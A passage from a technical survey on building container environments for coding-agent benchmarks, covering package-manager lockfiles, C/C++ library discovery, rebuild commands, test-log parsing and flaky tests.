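The lockfile's name shows which package manager the maintainers used, with `pnpm-lock.yaml` for pnpm and `yarn.lock` for Yarn. Switching to npm often fails at once, because pnpm and newer versions of Yarn let a package refer to another in the same workspace as `workspace:*`, which npm doesn't support. Switching from npm to pnpm can fail later, when code imports a package it never declared as a dependency. npm places most packages at the top level of `node_modules`, where any code can import them, while pnpm by default exposes only the declared ones.

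The package manager's version matters too. Kochan's *pnpm 11.0* lists changes that would each affect an old repository. pnpm 11 needs Node 22 or later, so it can't run in an image with the Node 16 that a webpack 4 project needs. It no longer reads the `pnpm` section of `package.json`, which many projects use to force particular versions of indirect dependencies. By default, it also makes the installation fail when a dependency has unreviewed install scripts, so the error at least appears at the step that causes it.

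Many repositories avoid these problems by naming an exact release in the `packageManager` field. Recent versions of pnpm download and run the pnpm release named there. If the field is missing, the builder can estimate the right release from the lockfile's format and the commit date.

Even a complete lockfile can contain an address that the container can't use. For dependencies hosted on GitHub, pnpm 11 sometimes recorded an SSH address, which works only with a key registered with GitHub, and a fresh container has no such key. pnpm 12, released in August 2026, records the public web address instead but doesn't change existing lockfile entries. If the repository is public, the builder can configure git to replace the SSH address with the public one.

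A monorepo's packages may still need building after installation. If one package imports another's compiled output, its tests fail until the other package is compiled, and `pnpm install` usually doesn't compile it. The build command is normally among the scripts in `package.json`, but its name varies by project.

### Cargo with and without a lockfile

Rust has fewer tools to choose from. Cargo resolves dependencies, compiles them and runs the tests, and nearly every Rust project uses it. For a project with a lockfile and no native dependencies, the Dockerfile is about as short as the Python one:

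```dockerfile
FROM rust:1.79
WORKDIR /repo
COPY . .
RUN cargo test --locked --no-run
CMD ["cargo", "test", "--locked", "--offline"]
```

The `RUN` line downloads the dependencies and compiles the project and its tests without running them. `--locked` has the same purpose as `npm ci` and makes Cargo stop if it would have to change the lockfile. Maven requests a test component only when the tests start, but Cargo avoids this problem because Rust's basic test framework comes with the compiler. When an agent edits a file, the next `cargo test` recompiles whatever the edit affects.

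A Rust package is called a crate, and a project lists the crates it needs in `Cargo.toml`. The entry `time = "0.3.20"` allows any version from 0.3.20 up to but not including 0.4.0, not just 0.3.20 itself. This is because Cargo follows semantic versioning, a convention in which a change to the first non-zero number signals that existing code may break. Without a lockfile, Cargo generally picks the newest version in the range.

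Cargo allows only one version of a crate within each compatible range. If one dependency needs version 0.7 of the crate `rand` and another needs 0.8, Cargo compiles both because it treats those versions as incompatible. If one dependency requires exactly 1.0.100 of some crate and another requires at least 1.0.150, Cargo reports an error.

Many old commits of Rust libraries have no `Cargo.lock`. Until August 2023, the official advice was to commit the file for programs but not for libraries, because a library's lockfile has no effect on the projects that use the library. `cargo new --lib` also made git ignore the file in new libraries. Rust's developers then dropped the advice and left the decision to each project. Benchmark tasks often come from popular libraries, so the old practice affects many of them.

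An old commit without a lockfile gets recent dependencies, which may need a recent compiler. If the builder picks Rust 1.70 to match a commit from 2023, Cargo may download a crate that has since moved to Rust's 2024 edition. Cargo then stops, because only version 1.85 or later can read that crate's `Cargo.toml`. Using a new compiler usually solves this, since Rust's developers promise that old code will keep compiling, with a few exceptions. For a commit with a lockfile, a compiler from the time of the commit is safer.

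Cargo has had a partial remedy since Rust 1.84, released in January 2025. Authors can state the oldest compiler their crate supports in a field called `rust-version`, and Cargo can now prefer dependency versions that work with the minimum the project declares, or with the installed compiler if it declares none. This is the default for projects that use the 2024 edition, and a builder can turn it on for older ones with an environment variable. The feature depends on authors filling in the field, which has existed only since October 2021, and the versions it picks may still be newer than the ones the maintainers tested.

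### Rust 1.80 and the time crate

Rust 1.80, released in July 2024, was one of the exceptions to the promise. Take a command-line program whose lockfile from January 2024 contains version 0.3.31 of `time`, a widely used crate for dates and times. In an image with Rust 1.79, the program compiles. In an image with Rust 1.80, Cargo downloads the same files, confirms that their checksums match and then fails to compile `time`:

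```text
error[E0282]: type annotations needed for `Box<_>`
```

The crate contained a line that collected a series of values into a `Box`, a container type, without specifying which kind, so the compiler had to infer it. Only one kind was possible until Rust 1.80 also allowed text to be collected into a `Box`. The addition was useful, but with two candidates the compiler could no longer infer the type, even though the crate had not changed.

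Running `cargo update -p time` installs version 0.3.35 of `time`, which contains a fix, but it also changes the lockfile and therefore the snapshot the agent is supposed to work on. Using Rust 1.79 instead leaves the repository unchanged.

A project can prevent this failure with a file called `rust-toolchain.toml`:

```toml
[toolchain]
channel = "1.79.0"
```

Rustup, the standard installer for Rust, reads the file and uses that compiler, downloading it if necessary. The file is optional, and many of these files contain `stable` instead of a version number, which means the newest stable release when the toolchain is installed. If a commit has no exact version specified, its date is a good guide to the right one, because Rust has a new release every six weeks and the maintainers probably used a recent one.

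### Build scripts and system libraries

A crate can contain a file called `build.rs`, a program that Cargo compiles and runs before it compiles the crate. Crates that connect Rust to a C library usually have one, and by convention their names end in `-sys`. The build script of `openssl-sys`, for example, searches the system for OpenSSL, and the build fails if the development files are missing. Building it on Debian requires the packages `libssl-dev` and `pkg-config`.

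The error message from `openssl-sys` includes these package names, so a setup agent can fix the problem about as easily as a missing Python module. The error messages from other crates show only that a library is missing, and the agent has to work out which system package contains it. Some crates avoid this search by including the library's C source code and compiling it during the build, which requires a C compiler and sometimes other tools.

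The system library can also be too new. Versions of `openssl-sys` from before late 2021 stop with an error if they find OpenSSL 3, which is the version in Debian 12. A project whose lockfile pins one of these versions needs an older base image or a separately installed OpenSSL 1.1. The same OpenSSL upgrade broke webpack 4, but through the copy bundled with Node rather than the system library.

### Go's minimum versions

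Go gets repeatable dependency versions without a conventional lockfile. Each project, which Go calls a module, has a `go.mod` file that lists the lowest acceptable version of each dependency. Go uses the lowest version that satisfies every requirement. If one dependency needs at least version 1.1 of a logging library, another needs at least 1.3, and the newest release is 1.5, Go picks 1.3. Without a lockfile, npm and Cargo would normally pick 1.5, and next year they might pick 1.6. New releases don't change Go's choice unless someone edits a `go.mod` file.

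A second file, `go.sum`, holds hashes that Go uses to check the modules it downloads. By default, Go downloads modules through a public server that Google runs, which usually keeps a copy of a module even if the author deletes the original repository.

Like Cargo, the official `go` tool resolves dependencies, builds code and runs tests. `go mod download` fetches the dependencies, and `go test ./...` compiles the project and runs all its tests. Go's standard library includes a test framework, so most projects use the same command, whereas JavaScript projects choose among several test runners.

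Go also handles its own version better than Node does. `go.mod` specifies a Go version, and since Go 1.21, released in August 2023, the `go` command treats this as a minimum and can download a newer toolchain if the installed one is too old. The official Go Docker images turn this download off, so there the command stops with an error that gives the required version. An image with a recent version of Go usually works for old commits too, because Go's developers take backward compatibility seriously.

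These rules help only once some version of Go is installed. *Speculative Forking* (Shi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup agent that worked on frostdb, a database written in Go, starting from a small Linux image without Go. The agent's first attempt ran for 19.3 minutes before it failed because the toolchain was missing. The second attempt, with Go installed, succeeded in 9.1 minutes. The fix was a single installation command, and an official Go image would have made it unnecessary.

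Some Go projects are harder to build. Packages can include C code, which needs a C compiler and sometimes system libraries. Modules arrived in 2018, so earlier commits rely on third-party tools that few people still use. But a typical Go project from the past five years takes fewer decisions to build than a typical Python project.

None of the four package managers below records which system libraries a project needs, so which ones are present depends on the base image and what the builder installs in it.

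| Tool and files | Packages | Toolchain | System libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm: `package-lock.json` | Exact versions and hashes | Not pinned; the file only copies the Node ranges that packages declare | Not pinned |
| pnpm: `pnpm-lock.yaml` | Exact versions and hashes | Exact version of Node, if the project declares a runtime (pnpm 10.14 or later) | Not pinned |
| Cargo: `Cargo.lock` | Exact versions and hashes | Not pinned; a separate `rust-toolchain.toml` can name an exact compiler | Not pinned |
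| Go: `go.mod` and `go.sum` | Versions that follow from the stated minimums, with hashes | Minimum version of Go | Not pinned |

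## CMake and autotools: dependencies without a standard package manager

C and C++ projects depend mostly on system libraries, which `package-lock.json`, `Cargo.lock` and `go.mod` don't list. C and C++ have no registry that nearly every project uses, so many repositories contain no list of packages for an installer to download. Instead, their build files contain checks that search the machine for each library and use the copy they find. If a library is missing, the build stops or continues without it. The environment builder therefore has to install the libraries first, usually with the package manager of the Linux distribution in the base image.

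Version conflicts are less common when libraries come from a Linux distribution than in Maven or npm projects. A Debian release normally has one version of each library, and Debian's developers have already built them to work together. The hard part is finding out which packages a project needs and what their names are in the distribution.

### How CMake finds a library

CMake reads a file called `CMakeLists.txt` and generates instructions for a simpler build tool such as make. Take an invented recipe manager, written in C, that imports files with the XML library libxml2. Its Dockerfile could look like this:

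```dockerfile
FROM debian:12
RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y build-essential cmake libxml2-dev
WORKDIR /repo
COPY . .
RUN cmake -B build && cmake --build build
CMD ["sh", "-c", "cmake --build build && ctest --test-dir build"]
```

The first `cmake` command configures the project, the second compiles it, and `ctest` runs the tests. The test command recompiles the project first so that the tests run on the agent's edited code. The file is short, but the builder has to work out which packages to list after `apt-get install`.

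Suppose `CMakeLists.txt` contains the line `find_package(LibXml2 2.9 REQUIRED)`. According to CMake's *find_package*, the search normally goes as follows:

1. CMake looks for a script called `FindLibXml2.cmake`, first in folders the project has specified and then among the scripts that come with CMake. The script searches for the library's headers (files that declare its functions) and its compiled code.
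2. If this doesn't find the package, CMake looks for a configuration file such as `LibXml2Config.cmake`, which the library's own installation puts on the disk. It searches a long list of folders, including any the user has named in `CMAKE_PREFIX_PATH`.
3. CMake or the script compares the installed version with the requested one, if the package supports this.
4. CMake sets the variable `LibXml2_FOUND`. If the package is missing, the word `REQUIRED` makes CMake stop with an error.

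CMake's `find_package` can locate a library through a configuration file or a search script. Configuration files tend to be more reliable, because search scripts usually come from outside the library and can go out of date. Neither method normally downloads anything. Pip uses a version requirement to choose a package, while `find_package` only checks whether the copy already installed meets it.

### pkg-config and the configure script

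Many projects find libraries with pkg-config, a program that works with any build system. Nicholson's *Guide to pkg-config* explains that a library installs a small text file ending in `.pc`, which contains the library's version and the options the compiler needs. The command `pkg-config --cflags --libs libxml-2.0` reads `libxml-2.0.pc` and prints those options. If the project needs a newer version than the file lists, pkg-config prints both version numbers and fails.

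The autotools are an older set of GNU programs that includes Autoconf, which generates a shell script called `configure`. According to GNU, this script tests the machine for each feature the project needs or can use. For the recipe manager, it would first find a C compiler and check that it works. To test for a header, the script typically compiles a tiny program that includes that header. To test for a library, it either compiles and links a tiny program that calls one of the library's functions or runs pkg-config. It prints each result, saves the details in `config.log` and writes a `Makefile` with the right settings for the machine. The builder then runs `make` to compile the project and usually `make check` to test it.

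Because the script tests for features directly, it can run on systems its author never used. In an example from autotools.info's *Finding Libraries*, a script can look for the function `dlopen` both in a separate library, where it is on Linux, and in the standard C library, where it is on FreeBSD.

### From an error message to an apt package

Suppose the recipe manager uses autotools and the builder has forgotten `libxml2-dev`. The `configure` script runs pkg-config and stops with an error that includes this line:

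```text
No package 'libxml-2.0' found
```

The message also suggests adding the folder that contains `libxml-2.0.pc` to a search path, which won't help here because the file isn't on the machine. Spitzak complained in *Unintuitive error message for missing .pc file* that this suggestion had been wrong in every case he had seen, and that the solution was always to install the missing package.

Debian has no package called `libxml-2.0`. Installing `libxml2` doesn't fix the error, because that package contains only the compiled library that programs load when they run. The headers and the `.pc` file are in a separate package for developers, `libxml2-dev`. The command `apt-file search libxml-2.0.pc` finds it by searching the file lists of all Debian packages.

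The same library is called `LibXml2` in CMake, `libxml-2.0` in pkg-config, `-lxml2` in the linker's options and `libxml2-dev` in apt. Unlike with `pyrainbird`, an agent can't just give the installer the name from the error message.

Each distribution also decides for itself how to divide software into packages and what to call them:

| Library | Debian and Ubuntu | Fedora | Alpine |
|---|---|---|---|
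| libxml2 | `libxml2-dev` | `libxml2-devel` | `libxml2-dev` |
| OpenSSL | `libssl-dev` | `openssl-devel` | `openssl-dev` |
| zlib | `zlib1g-dev` | `zlib-devel` | `zlib-dev` |

Some package names are misleading even within one distribution. Debian's `libpcre3-dev` contains an older version of the regular expression library PCRE than `libpcre2-dev` does. Debian 13 dropped the older library, so an installation command that works on Debian 12 can fail on Debian 13.

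Fedora makes the search easier because its packages record which `.pc` files they contain. The command `dnf install 'pkgconfig(libxml-2.0)'` installs the right package even if the builder doesn't know its name.

A setup agent therefore has to take the base image into account. The agent that Shi and colleagues tested on frostdb recognised an Alpine image and proposed installing Go with Alpine's `apk` instead of `apt`. Choosing the right package is harder than choosing the installer. Guo and colleagues found that their agent often failed to identify which package would fix a linker error.

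### Why a git checkout may have no configure script

Installation instructions for autotools projects often begin with `./configure`, but that file may be missing from a git checkout. Autoconf generates the script from `configure.ac`, a shorter file that maintainers write. Maintainers include the script in release archives so that users don't need Autoconf. According to GNU's *Version Control*, some maintainers also commit the generated files to the repository, while others leave them out.

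If the `configure` script is missing, the builder has to generate it, usually with `autoreconf -i` or a script in the repository called `autogen.sh` or `bootstrap`. This requires Autoconf and often Automake, Libtool and other tools, sometimes at particular versions. Taking `configure` from a release archive is risky because its checks may differ from those in a script generated at the task's commit.

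If pkg-config isn't installed when the builder generates `configure`, Autoconf may not recognise the pkg-config instruction in `configure.ac` and copy it unchanged into the script. The script then stops with a shell syntax error. The shell usually prints the line it couldn't read, which includes the name `libxml-2.0`, but the error doesn't show that pkg-config was missing. Installing pkg-config doesn't repair the existing script, so the builder also has to generate it again.

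Builds can also fail when a repository includes the files that autotools generates. Git timestamps files at checkout, not commit time, so `configure.ac` can appear newer than `configure`. Make then tries to regenerate `configure` and fails if autotools is missing, even though the committed copy was current. GNU suggests a small script that resets the timestamps in the right order.

### Features that disappear without an error

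Many libraries are optional. In this version of the recipe manager's build file, the XML importer and its test exist only if CMake finds libxml2:

```cmake
find_package(LibXml2 QUIET)
if(LibXml2_FOUND)
  add_library(xml_import src/xml_import.c)
  target_link_libraries(xml_import LibXml2::LibXml2)
  add_executable(test_xml tests/test_xml.c)
  target_link_libraries(test_xml xml_import)
  add_test(NAME xml_import COMMAND test_xml)
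endif()
```

Without `REQUIRED`, CMake continues when the library is missing, and `QUIET` suppresses the message about it. The project compiles, `ctest` runs the remaining tests, and all of them pass. Autotools projects can do the same, because developers can specify in the pkg-config check what happens when a library is absent.

Suppose the task is to fix a bug in the XML importer. The new test never runs, so the remaining tests pass both before and after the fix, and the builder discards a good task. Running only the missing test doesn't reveal the problem either, because by default `ctest` prints that it found no tests but still reports success, much as Maven does with an old version of Surefire. The option `--no-tests=error` makes `ctest` fail instead.

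If the task concerns another part of the program, the environment looks valid and the builder keeps it. But the importer's test isn't among the pass-to-pass tests, so an agent can break the importer without losing any reward. Pytest normally lists tests it skips because of a missing module, but CMake never registers this one, so it doesn't appear in the test log.

A newer compiler can also cause a `configure` script to miss an installed feature. GCC 14, released in 2024, rejects some old-style C code that earlier versions accepted with a warning. If an old script's test program uses that style, the program fails to compile, and the script may record the feature as missing.

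Builders can compare the number of tests with the number in the maintainers' test logs, or read the list of enabled features that many projects print after configuration. Recent versions of CMake also have a setting, `CMAKE_FIND_REQUIRED`, that makes every package required unless the project marks it as optional. This setting is too strict for projects that search for several alternative libraries but need only one.

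### Dependencies that arrive as source code

Some projects avoid system packages by including other projects' source code. One way is a git submodule, a link to an exact commit of another repository. This fixes the version as firmly as a lockfile does, provided the other repository still exists. An ordinary `git clone` leaves the submodule's folder empty, and CMake then often stops because the folder has no `CMakeLists.txt`. The command `git submodule update --init --recursive` fills the folder.

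CMake's FetchContent module downloads source code during configuration. Developers specify a release, a commit or a branch, and the code on a branch can change. For example, a hypothetical 2022 commit compiles its code as C++11 and downloads the test framework GoogleTest from GoogleTest's main branch. GoogleTest supported C++11 at the time but now requires C++17, so the tests no longer compile. The builder can fix this without changing the repository by downloading an older GoogleTest release and setting `FETCHCONTENT_SOURCE_DIR_GOOGLETEST` to its location.

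FetchContent can also cause problems offline. If an agent edits `CMakeLists.txt`, the next build reconfigures the project and may try to contact the server. After the first download, the builder can set `FETCHCONTENT_FULLY_DISCONNECTED` so CMake uses the existing copy.

Conan and vcpkg come closest to a standard package manager for C and C++. Both have large collections of recipes for building libraries. A project lists its dependencies in a file such as `conanfile.txt` or `vcpkg.json`, and the tool downloads or compiles them and makes them available to CMake's `find_package`. Package names are the same on every Linux distribution, and both tools can pin versions.

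vcpkg and Conan help most when the maintainers already use them. For other projects, whoever builds the environment has to write the dependency list and may end up testing against library versions the maintainers never used. Both tools still need a suitable compiler. Unless it has a cached copy, vcpkg compiles libraries from source, which takes time and memory. Some Conan recipes rely on system packages, and recipes can break when the build tools change. In *Building recipes with CMake 4.0*, jcar87 warned Conan's contributors that a new CMake release would reject the build files of some older libraries.

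### CMake 4.0 and old build files

Nearly every `CMakeLists.txt` begins by naming the oldest version of CMake that the project supports, for example `cmake_minimum_required(VERSION 2.8.12)`. The line also affects how newer versions of CMake treat the project, because when CMake's developers change its behaviour, they often keep the old behaviour for projects with an older minimum version.

CMake 4.0, released in March 2025, dropped much of its compatibility with older CMake versions. It stops with an error if a project declares a minimum CMake version below 3.5, which dates from 2016. CMake had printed a warning for such projects since version 3.27, according to its *DEPRECATED POLICY VERSIONS*. The declared minimum is a poor guide to a project's age, because maintainers had little reason to raise it while the old number still worked.

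Whether the builder meets this error depends on where the image gets CMake. Installing it with apt on Debian 12 gives version 3.25, which accepts the compression library. Running `pip install cmake` gives the newest release, which rejects it with an error that begins:

```text
Compatibility with CMake < 3.5 has been removed from CMake.
```

In the CMake forum thread *Policy changes in CMake version 4.0.0*, a developer named Frédéric wrote that his team's automated builds broke overnight when two package sources switched to the new version, and that the team took a while to find out why.

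This error is easier to fix than Gradle's "major version 61" error because the message includes a fix, the option `-DCMAKE_POLICY_VERSION_MINIMUM=3.5`. The option makes CMake treat the project as though its minimum version were 3.5. It may not apply to a bundled dependency that the project configures in a separate CMake run. Setting an environment variable of the same name, which CMake 4.0 also introduced, covers those runs and any that the agent starts later.

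The option can change how the project builds, since CMake has removed the old behaviour. Installing an earlier release with `pip install "cmake<4"` is safer for an old commit. Builders will probably face the same choice again, because CMake has warned since version 3.31 about projects that declare a minimum version below 3.10.

### What stopped Guo and colleagues' C++ builds

Roughly three-quarters of the C++ tasks in Guo and colleagues' tests ended without a passing environment. They examined the failures and reported five main causes:

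| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memory ran out during compilation | 22% | The game engine Godot |
| Unusual build system | 20% | The robotics toolkit Drake |
| Installation of very large dependencies failed | 18% | MoveIt 2, which needs the robotics framework ROS 2 |
| System development library missing | 8% | Qt6Keychain, which stores passwords |
| Download timed out | 5% | Submodules and large files from other servers |

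These add up to 73%, and Guo and colleagues don't give causes for the other 27%. Some of the rest may be CMake errors. Guo and colleagues write elsewhere that compilation errors from complex CMake configurations dominate the C and C++ failures, but the list has no category for them.

The percentages also come from only a few repositories. The benchmark has 100 C++ tasks, five from each of 20 repositories. Each model fails about 75 tasks, so a repository whose five tasks all fail makes up nearly 7% of that model's failures. One or two repositories could therefore account for the smaller percentages.

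The unusual build systems and missing libraries, together 28%, come from the way C++ projects are built. Besides CMake and autotools, a C++ project may use Bazel, SCons or another system with its own setup rules. The experiment's limits also played a part, because the agent had at most five rounds and three hours per task and might have worked out some of these systems with more attempts.

Memory failures depend much more on the container in which the build runs. C++ compilers can need a lot of memory because they generate separate code for each type used with a template, but whether they run out depends on the container's memory limit and how many files the build compiles at once. Running `make -j64` in a container limited to 16 GB leaves 64 compilers with an average of 256 MB each. When the memory runs out, the operating system kills a compiler and the build fails. Running `make -j4` or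 raising the limit may fix this without changing the project's dependencies.

Download timeouts also depend mainly on the network and the servers. Together with the memory failures, they make up 27%. The 18% from large dependencies has mixed causes. ROS 2 projects need gigabytes of packages, but some installations failed because of broken package servers or dropped connections.

Comparing languages in identical sandboxes doesn't separate these causes. The same memory limit rarely stops a Python project, because pip usually installs prebuilt wheels. The gap between Python and C++ could therefore be smaller than Guo and colleagues found if the sandbox had more memory and a local copy of the packages.

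The 8% figure for missing libraries understates how often package names cause trouble, because it counts only failures that remained after the agent's repair attempts. It excludes missing packages that the agent managed to identify and the time the agent spent identifying them.

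## What must be repeated for every task after installation

An environment builder installs the dependencies once and stores them in the image. But compiling the code, running the tests and reading the results must be repeated for every task, and for every attempt an agent makes at it. A training run can include thousands of attempts. Most Python projects don't need compiling, and most use pytest, so their results come in one familiar format.

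### Old binaries and the rebuild command

Suppose an agent fixes a bug in the recipe manager's XML importer by editing `src/xml_import.c`, and the harness then runs `ctest --test-dir build`. CTest runs the `test_xml` binary that the image build compiled from the old source. That binary still contains the bug, so the test fails and the agent gets no reward for a correct fix.

The same mistake can also make the builder lose the task. If the builder applies the maintainer's fix and reruns the tests without compiling, the results are the same as before the fix. No test goes from failing to passing, so the builder discards the task.

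To prevent this in compiled languages such as C and C++, Badertdinov and colleagues have their setup agent add a rebuild step before the tests. When the command joins the two steps with `&&`, as in `cmake --build build && ctest --test-dir build`, the tests run only if the build succeeds. With a semicolon instead, CTest runs the old programs after a failed build, so a patch that doesn't compile can appear to pass the existing tests.

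Java, Rust and Go projects usually don't need a separate compile command, because `mvn test`, `cargo test` and `go test` also compile the code, though compiling still takes time.

The builder also has to choose between a clean build, which recompiles everything, and an incremental one, in which a tool such as make compares file timestamps and recompiles only what an edit affects. An incremental build may take seconds after a change to one C file, but a change to a header that most files include recompiles nearly the whole project. Incremental builds are also less reliable, as Zan and colleagues found with their partly compiled Java projects.

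Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RepoLaunch*, treat rebuilding as a problem separate from installation. From the build process P, their pipeline selects a shorter sequence of commands, P_R, that should still work after someone edits the code. If R′ is the edited repository and B′ is the container that holds it, the requirement is

ε(R′, δ(B′, P_R)) = 0,

where ε is 0 if the build succeeds. Nobody can test this for every possible edit, so an agent runs the shortened commands in the container and revises them until they work. P_R also has to install any dependencies that the edit adds. In a container without network access, this works only if the image already contains them.

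A single stage produces the rebuild command, the test command and a program to read the test output. Among tasks whose repositories had already built, this stage succeeded on 86.4% for C and C++, compared with 92.3% for JavaScript and TypeScript, 93.9% for Java, 94.9% for Go and 95.3% for C#. Li and colleagues don't report the three jobs separately, so the rebuild command may not be the reason for the lower C and C++ rate. They also turned off an option that sends failures back to the setup agent, so the system could probably do better in every language.

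### When one missing function stops every test

In a hypothetical Java calendar library with 200 tests, a pull request adds a method called `isBridgeDay` and a test that calls it. To check that the new test fails before the fix, the builder adds only the test to the old code and runs `mvn test`. The test doesn't compile because the old code has no `isBridgeDay`, so Maven stops before Surefire starts, and the builder gets no result for the new test or the 200 existing ones.

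In Python, the call fails only when the test reaches it, so pytest reports one failure and 200 passes. Python loses this advantage if the test file imports the new function by name at the top. Pytest then can't load the file, and by default it runs no tests. With `--continue-on-collection-errors`, it still runs the tests in the other files.

How many results go missing depends on the tool:

| Test command | Tests with no result if one test calls a missing function |
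|---|---|
| `pytest` | None if only the test itself refers to the function; by default all if the file imports it by name |
| `jest`, with plain JavaScript | Usually none |
| `go test ./...` | All tests in the same package |
| `mvn test` | All tests in the same module and, by default, in modules built after it |
| `cargo test` | All |
| `cmake --build build && ctest --test-dir build` | All |

A build that fails before the fix is applied is a problem for any builder who compares results test by test, as SWE-bench does. Without earlier results, the builder can't list the pass-to-pass tests, and the failure could also mean that the environment is broken. *SWE-Bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier pipelines had to discard these tasks as errors. This excluded many feature requests, because their tests often call code that doesn't exist yet.

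SWE-Bench++ therefore runs the tests on three versions of the repository:

- Base, the commit before the pull request;
- Before, which is Base plus the pull request's changes to the test files;
- After, which includes the whole pull request.

If the Before state builds, the usual rules apply. If it fails to build because the tests refer to something the pull request introduces, the pipeline treats the failure as confirmation that the feature was missing and counts every newly added test that passes in the After state as fail-to-pass.

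For the calendar library, 200 tests pass in the Base run, the Before run gives no results, and 201 tests pass in the After run. The Base run shows that the environment worked until the builder added the new test. The builder can also use the Base results in place of the missing Before results when listing the pass-to-pass tests.

The rule is less exact than running each test. If the pull request also adds a test for an older method that already worked, that test counts as fail-to-pass too, even though it might have passed before the fix if it had compiled.

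Li and colleagues use a simpler rule and accept tests that fail, are skipped or don't run before the fix and pass afterwards. Guo and colleagues don't need a special rule, because they already count a failed build as a failure. Without a Base run, though, a download that times out before the fix can look the same as a missing feature.

In a sample of 488 SWE-Bench++ tasks, 38.5% of the linked issues were feature requests, compared with about 9% in SWE-bench. The three-version rule probably accounts for only part of the difference, since many feature requests in Python and JavaScript don't stop the tests from running.

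Missing functions also cause trouble when an agent attempts the task. The agent doesn't see the new test, so it may name its method `isBridge` instead of `isBridgeDay`. In Python, only the new test fails, but in Java the tests don't compile, so the log doesn't show whether the agent broke anything else. To make such tasks fair, Wang and colleagues add the required names and signatures to the task description, and use a failed build in Before as one sign that a task needs them. Badertdinov and colleagues also supply the names and signatures that the tests use.

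Compile errors can also leave a model with little to learn from. In an experiment on speeding up single C++ programs, *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives zero reward if the program doesn't compile or fails any test, so a missing semicolon gets the same reward as a wrong algorithm. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2025) instead gives partial credit, using print statements that record how far a program gets. A C++ program that doesn't compile prints nothing, so this method would need another signal for it.

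A missing dependency can stop a Java test suite in the same way. *RepoGenesis* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on writing complete web services from written requirements, and also gives them a `pom.xml` for Java projects and a `requirements.txt` for Python ones. The paper reports that these files improve test results much more in Java than in Python. Without the `pom.xml`, a model may import the JSON library Gson when the project uses Jackson, and a single import that the compiler can't resolve stops every test. A Python service can still pass tests that never reach the missing import.

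Peng and colleagues give no figures with this explanation, but their count of errors supports it. Dependency problems made up 44.7% of the 103 Java failures and 11.5% of the 174 Python failures. However, the Java services started successfully in 41.67% of attempts, compared with 28.41% for Python. Peng and colleagues attribute this difference to Java's standardized build systems, though the Java figure comes from only eight projects. An existing Maven repository has a `pom.xml`, so the finding about dependency errors matters to coding agents mainly when they add or remove a dependency.

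### Reading the test results

After the tests run, the harness needs the name and result of each one. It gets them with a parser, a small program that reads the log and marks each test as passed, failed or skipped. With pytest this is easy, because its verbose mode prints one line per test. Other tools print their results differently:

| Tool | What it prints when a test passes |
|---|---|
| pytest, verbose mode | `tests/test_xml.py::test_title PASSED` |
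| CTest | `1/3 Test #1: xml_import ..... Passed 0.02 sec` |
| GoogleTest | `[       OK ] XmlImport.ReadsTitle (3 ms)` |
| Catch2 | By default, no line for the test, only a total at the end |
| Surefire | By default, one line of totals for each test class |
| Jest (verbose mode) and Mocha | `✓ reads the title`, indented under the name of its group |

A project can register a program containing 300 GoogleTest tests as a single CTest test. If one of the 300 always fails in the container, CTest reports a failure both before and after the fix, so the builder can't use the task. The builder can avoid this by running the GoogleTest program directly and reading the result of each test from its output.

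Some other languages have more formats than Python, and some have fewer. SWE-Bench++ has two fixed parsers for Python, one for pytest and one for Django's test runner. It has four for C and C++, five for JavaScript and TypeScript, and one each for Go and Rust.

Many test tools can also write their results to an XML file in a format that JUnit made common:

```xml
<testcase classname="HolidayTest" name="easter" time="0.004"/>
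<testcase classname="HolidayTest" name="isBridgeDay" time="0.002">
  <failure message="expected: true but was: false"/>
</testcase>
```

Surefire and Gradle write XML test reports by default, while pytest, CTest and GoogleTest write them only when given an option. Badertdinov and colleagues tell their setup agent to use XML where it can and to print the reports at the end of the test command. They found this especially useful for Scala, where the order and names of tests in the ordinary output can change between runs.

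XML reports can be out of date just as binaries can. Surefire saves its reports in `target/surefire-reports`. If the builder ran the tests while making the image, the reports from that run are still there. If an agent's patch then fails to compile, a command that prints every XML file even after a failed build would show the old passes. Deleting the reports before each run prevents this.

For unfamiliar log formats, Badertdinov and colleagues have a language model write a parser from the log of a successful run and reuse it for the repository's other tasks. If the parser can't read some of those tasks' logs, the model tries again, up to five times. One or two parsers are enough for most repositories, but C and C++ projects often need more specialized ones.

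A test-log parser can run without errors and still report wrong results. The Elixir parser published by Badertdinov and colleagues identifies tests by name but not by module, so two tests with the same name in different modules share one result. It also counts a listed test as passed unless it finds a failure message for that test in the log, so a failed test can count as passed if the log ends too early.

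Wang and colleagues check for such mistakes by having a model change an assertion so that a test must fail, then confirming that the parser reports the failure. They use generated parsers only when the fixed ones don't work. Without the generated parsers, the benchmark would lose about 16% of its 11,133 tasks.

A correct parser doesn't fix flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. Badertdinov and colleagues run each task three times and keep it only if the results don't change. This removed 970 of 33,049 tasks, or about 3%. SWE-Bench++ also uses three runs.

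Running a test three times catches very unstable tests but misses many milder cases. A test that fails once in ten runs has about a 73% chance of giving the same result all three times. If kept, it would penalize many correct fixes over thousands of training attempts.

Caching can also hide flaky tests. Go can reuse an earlier pass if the code hasn't changed, and Gradle can skip tests whose inputs haven't changed, so three runs in one container may execute the tests only once. Badertdinov and colleagues tell their setup agent to clear or ignore such caches.

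### What rebuilding adds to training

As an illustration, assume that a training run includes 10,000 attempts on C++ tasks and that each rebuild takes three minutes. Rebuilding once per attempt, for the final tests, takes

10,000 × 3 minutes = 30,000 minutes = 500 hours

of container time. Agents usually compile while they work, too. If each attempt includes four more rebuilds, the total is 2,500 hours.

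For comparison, *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026) measured attempts of 150 actions on the Python library attrs. The containers and virtual machines needed 23.4 to 42.5 seconds per attempt, excluding the time the model spent generating text and the time to compute the reward. At that rate, 10,000 attempts take 65 to 118 hours. A single three-minute rebuild per attempt would take more than four times as long.

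Running 500 containers at once would cut the 500 hours to one hour, but the developer would still have to pay for all 500 hours. Graviet and colleagues make the same point about parallel training in general. They work at Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes, so they have a commercial interest, but this point is simple arithmetic.

The effect on the length of a training run may be smaller, because the agent's own work takes so long. *Dockerless* (2026) compares running the tests with two methods that judge a patch without running them. Across 7,680 attempts, the agent's work took an average of 2,308 seconds, while computing the reward took between 41 and 180 seconds, depending on the method. One three-minute rebuild would add about 8% to the agent's 2,308 seconds, and five would add 39%.

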